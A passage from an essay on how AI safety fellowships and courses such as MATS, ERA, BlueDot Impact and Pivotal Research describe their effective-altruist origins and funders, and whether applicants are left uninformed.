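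MATS's description of itself is also easy to misread. In its 2023 grant record, Open Philanthropy called MATS "an educational seminar and independent research program", in which scholars did independent research. On its home page, MATS now calls itself "an independent research fellowship". A newcomer could take this to mean that the fellowship is free of outside interests, but MATS gets nearly all its money through one grant-maker. It is legally independent, however, and there is no sign that anyone reordered the words to mislead.

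ERA's pages contain the least information about its origins. In 2023, ERA told EA Forum readers who its funder and fiscal sponsor were, and its team page still named its founder in late 2024. An applicant reading the three pages in the table would find the partner institutes, but not the funder, fiscal sponsor or founder.

ERA still claims its history, however. ERA's *Careers*, in a copy from January 2026, claims six years of supporting researchers and calls the organization one of the longest-running AI safety and governance talent programmes. CERI, its earliest predecessor, was then less than five years old. ERA is therefore counting CERI's years as its own, overstating the total, and using a description that fits only the years since it narrowed to AI.

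BlueDot Impact's short account of its history is the most likely to mislead readers. On its about page, the organization writes that it began in 2021 as "reading groups at the University of Cambridge". EA Cambridge, which had its own company, organized the courses, and one member of the movement remembers them as free classes designed for effective altruists. The courses did involve reading in groups, and many early participants may have been students, but a reader who didn't know this background would probably think they were a university activity.

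BlueDot also dates its first AI safety course to 2022, although Jamie Bernardi was running one in 2021. When it merged its websites, BlueDot Impact said it had always run the courses. The same people had run them, but the organization did not exist during the first rounds. Organizations often simplify their histories, and an about page need not be complete, but each of these simplifications happens to leave out EA Cambridge.

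The omission of funders is harder to excuse. BlueDot advertises that it has raised $71 million. Public records show about $32 million in Open Philanthropy grants, counting the 2024 grant at its reduced amount. Much of the rest probably arrived in 2026, since BlueDot lists only $5 million for 2024 and $25 million for 2025. That money might be a new grant from Coefficient Giving or a gift from someone unconnected with effective altruism. An applicant can't tell which, though the source matters for judging whose priorities BlueDot serves.

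### The organizers' possible replies

Defenders of the programmes can point out that most of the changes were public. Pivotal Research (2024) announced its new name on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, another discussion site popular with people in AI safety, and gave the old name in the first sentence. The fellowships have also kept recruiting on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main website, which they would be unlikely to do if they were trying to hide their connection with the movement. ERA advertised its 2027 fellowship there and asked community organizers to share the post, and Pivotal Research recruited there for summer 2026.

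This is good evidence against a plan to deceive, but it doesn't help an outsider much. Most EA Forum readers already knew where the programmes came from. Someone applying in 2026 is unlikely to look for a forum post from 2022, and MATS never wrote one.

The grants are also public. MATS publishes its own, but for the other programmes it is mainly the donor who does, so here too an applicant has to know where to look. What the applicant learns can depend on which record they find, since Good Ventures sometimes mentions the "EA community" where Open Philanthropy does not. Someone who reads only Open Philanthropy's version might conclude that effective altruism had nothing to do with the grant. The funder has also changed its name, so the applicant has to connect the old name with the new one.

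Anyone who looks for the programmes' origins will still find them. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* linked the leaders of an AI standards group to effective altruism partly through an old EA Forum account, a talk at a 2016 conference and a past employer. By those standards, someone could connect all four training organizations to the movement in an afternoon. The Review's method also shows the risk of leaving other people to disclose these links, because a hostile reporter can present one as a secret even if the organization announced it years ago.

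A third defence is that staff and participants need not share the founders' philosophy. The biographies MATS publishes support this. One research manager spent seven years analysing data for the Seattle Mariners baseball team. Another designed earthquake-resistant buildings and turned to AI safety after hearing Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, speak in 2024. At least eight staff mention taking or teaching a BlueDot course, more than mention effective altruism. People can now go from a BlueDot course to a job at MATS without coming across effective altruism by name.

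That makes it unfair to assume that a MATS employee or alumnus is an effective altruist. The origins still matter, because staff with no interest in the movement may be working on problems that its members chose. They may also be less able than the founders to explain those choices to an applicant.

The programmes' best answer to the charge of concealment is that they openly state the belief most likely to affect their teaching and research, which is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A co-director of Pivotal, posting as tobias h, wrote, "Advanced AI could go badly wrong for humanity," before explaining that Pivotal exists to lower that risk. ERA aims to mitigate "catastrophic risks from frontier AI". Someone who thinks these fears are unfounded can tell at once that the fellowship is not for them.

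It is harder for a newcomer to see why the founders chose AI over malaria or factory farming, and how closely the programmes, their advisers and their main funder are connected. The essay about the movement's soul expresses concern that people will forget why the founders made that choice, but an outsider has more practical reasons to care about the connections.

### A student who has never heard of effective altruism

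A Harvard student could have found Pivotal's fellowship through the university's careers service. Harvard FAS Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow* advertised the programme's seventh cohort, which would run in London from 9 February to 10 April 2026. It reported that alumni had gone to Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, and that 70% of recent applicants for an extension had received funding. A student could have found ERA through a similar listing, *ERA*, from C2D3, a University of Cambridge research centre.

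The number of cohorts in Pivotal's advertisement was a small clue to its past, because it included those run as CHERI. An applicant who looked further would have found the old name in the EA Forum entry. She might have had to open the entry's edit history, which few applicants would think of doing, to learn that CHERI had been a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland. A list of opportunities for effective altruists advertised the same round and included closer involvement with the movement among its possible benefits, though whoever compiled the list may have added this without asking Pivotal. Even so, readers of the two advertisements would have formed different ideas of what they were applying for.

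This hardly matters for her first decision, whether to spend nine weeks in London. She can read about the mentors, ask former fellows whether the work was any good, and decide whether she thinks AI is dangerous enough to study. If she took a free BlueDot course instead, it would take at most 25 hours, and she could leave after the first. A neutral name does her no harm in either case, and it may keep her from rejecting a good programme because of a vague memory of a crypto fraud.

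Suppose she applies for a job in the Trump administration and lists the fellowship on her CV. "Pivotal Research" would mean nothing to most people who read her application, so they would not hold it against her. But someone who had read the White House memo, which appeared in September 2026, more than five months after her fellowship ended, might ask why she had taken money from an effective altruist organization. She would have no answer ready, because she would not have known that anyone could describe Pivotal that way. Pivotal could not have predicted the memo, but it could have told her enough to prepare for the question.

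If she wrote a paper in London recommending stricter rules for AI companies, a legislator reading it would have good reason to ask who paid for it. Coefficient Giving has supported both the fellowship and organizations that campaign for such rules. Her argument could still be right, and she might have reached it without encouragement. But the legislator would read it differently from a paper by someone without such funding, just as they would if an AI company had paid. Here, not mentioning the funding could mislead people who never chose to deal with the fellowship and have no reason to research it.

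Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that he saw the recent hostility as a chance to open up, since "people are curious to learn about us now". The training organizations could do the same without taking back their old names. Pivotal, for example, could add this note to its website and its fellows' papers: "Formerly the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland. Supported by Coefficient Giving."
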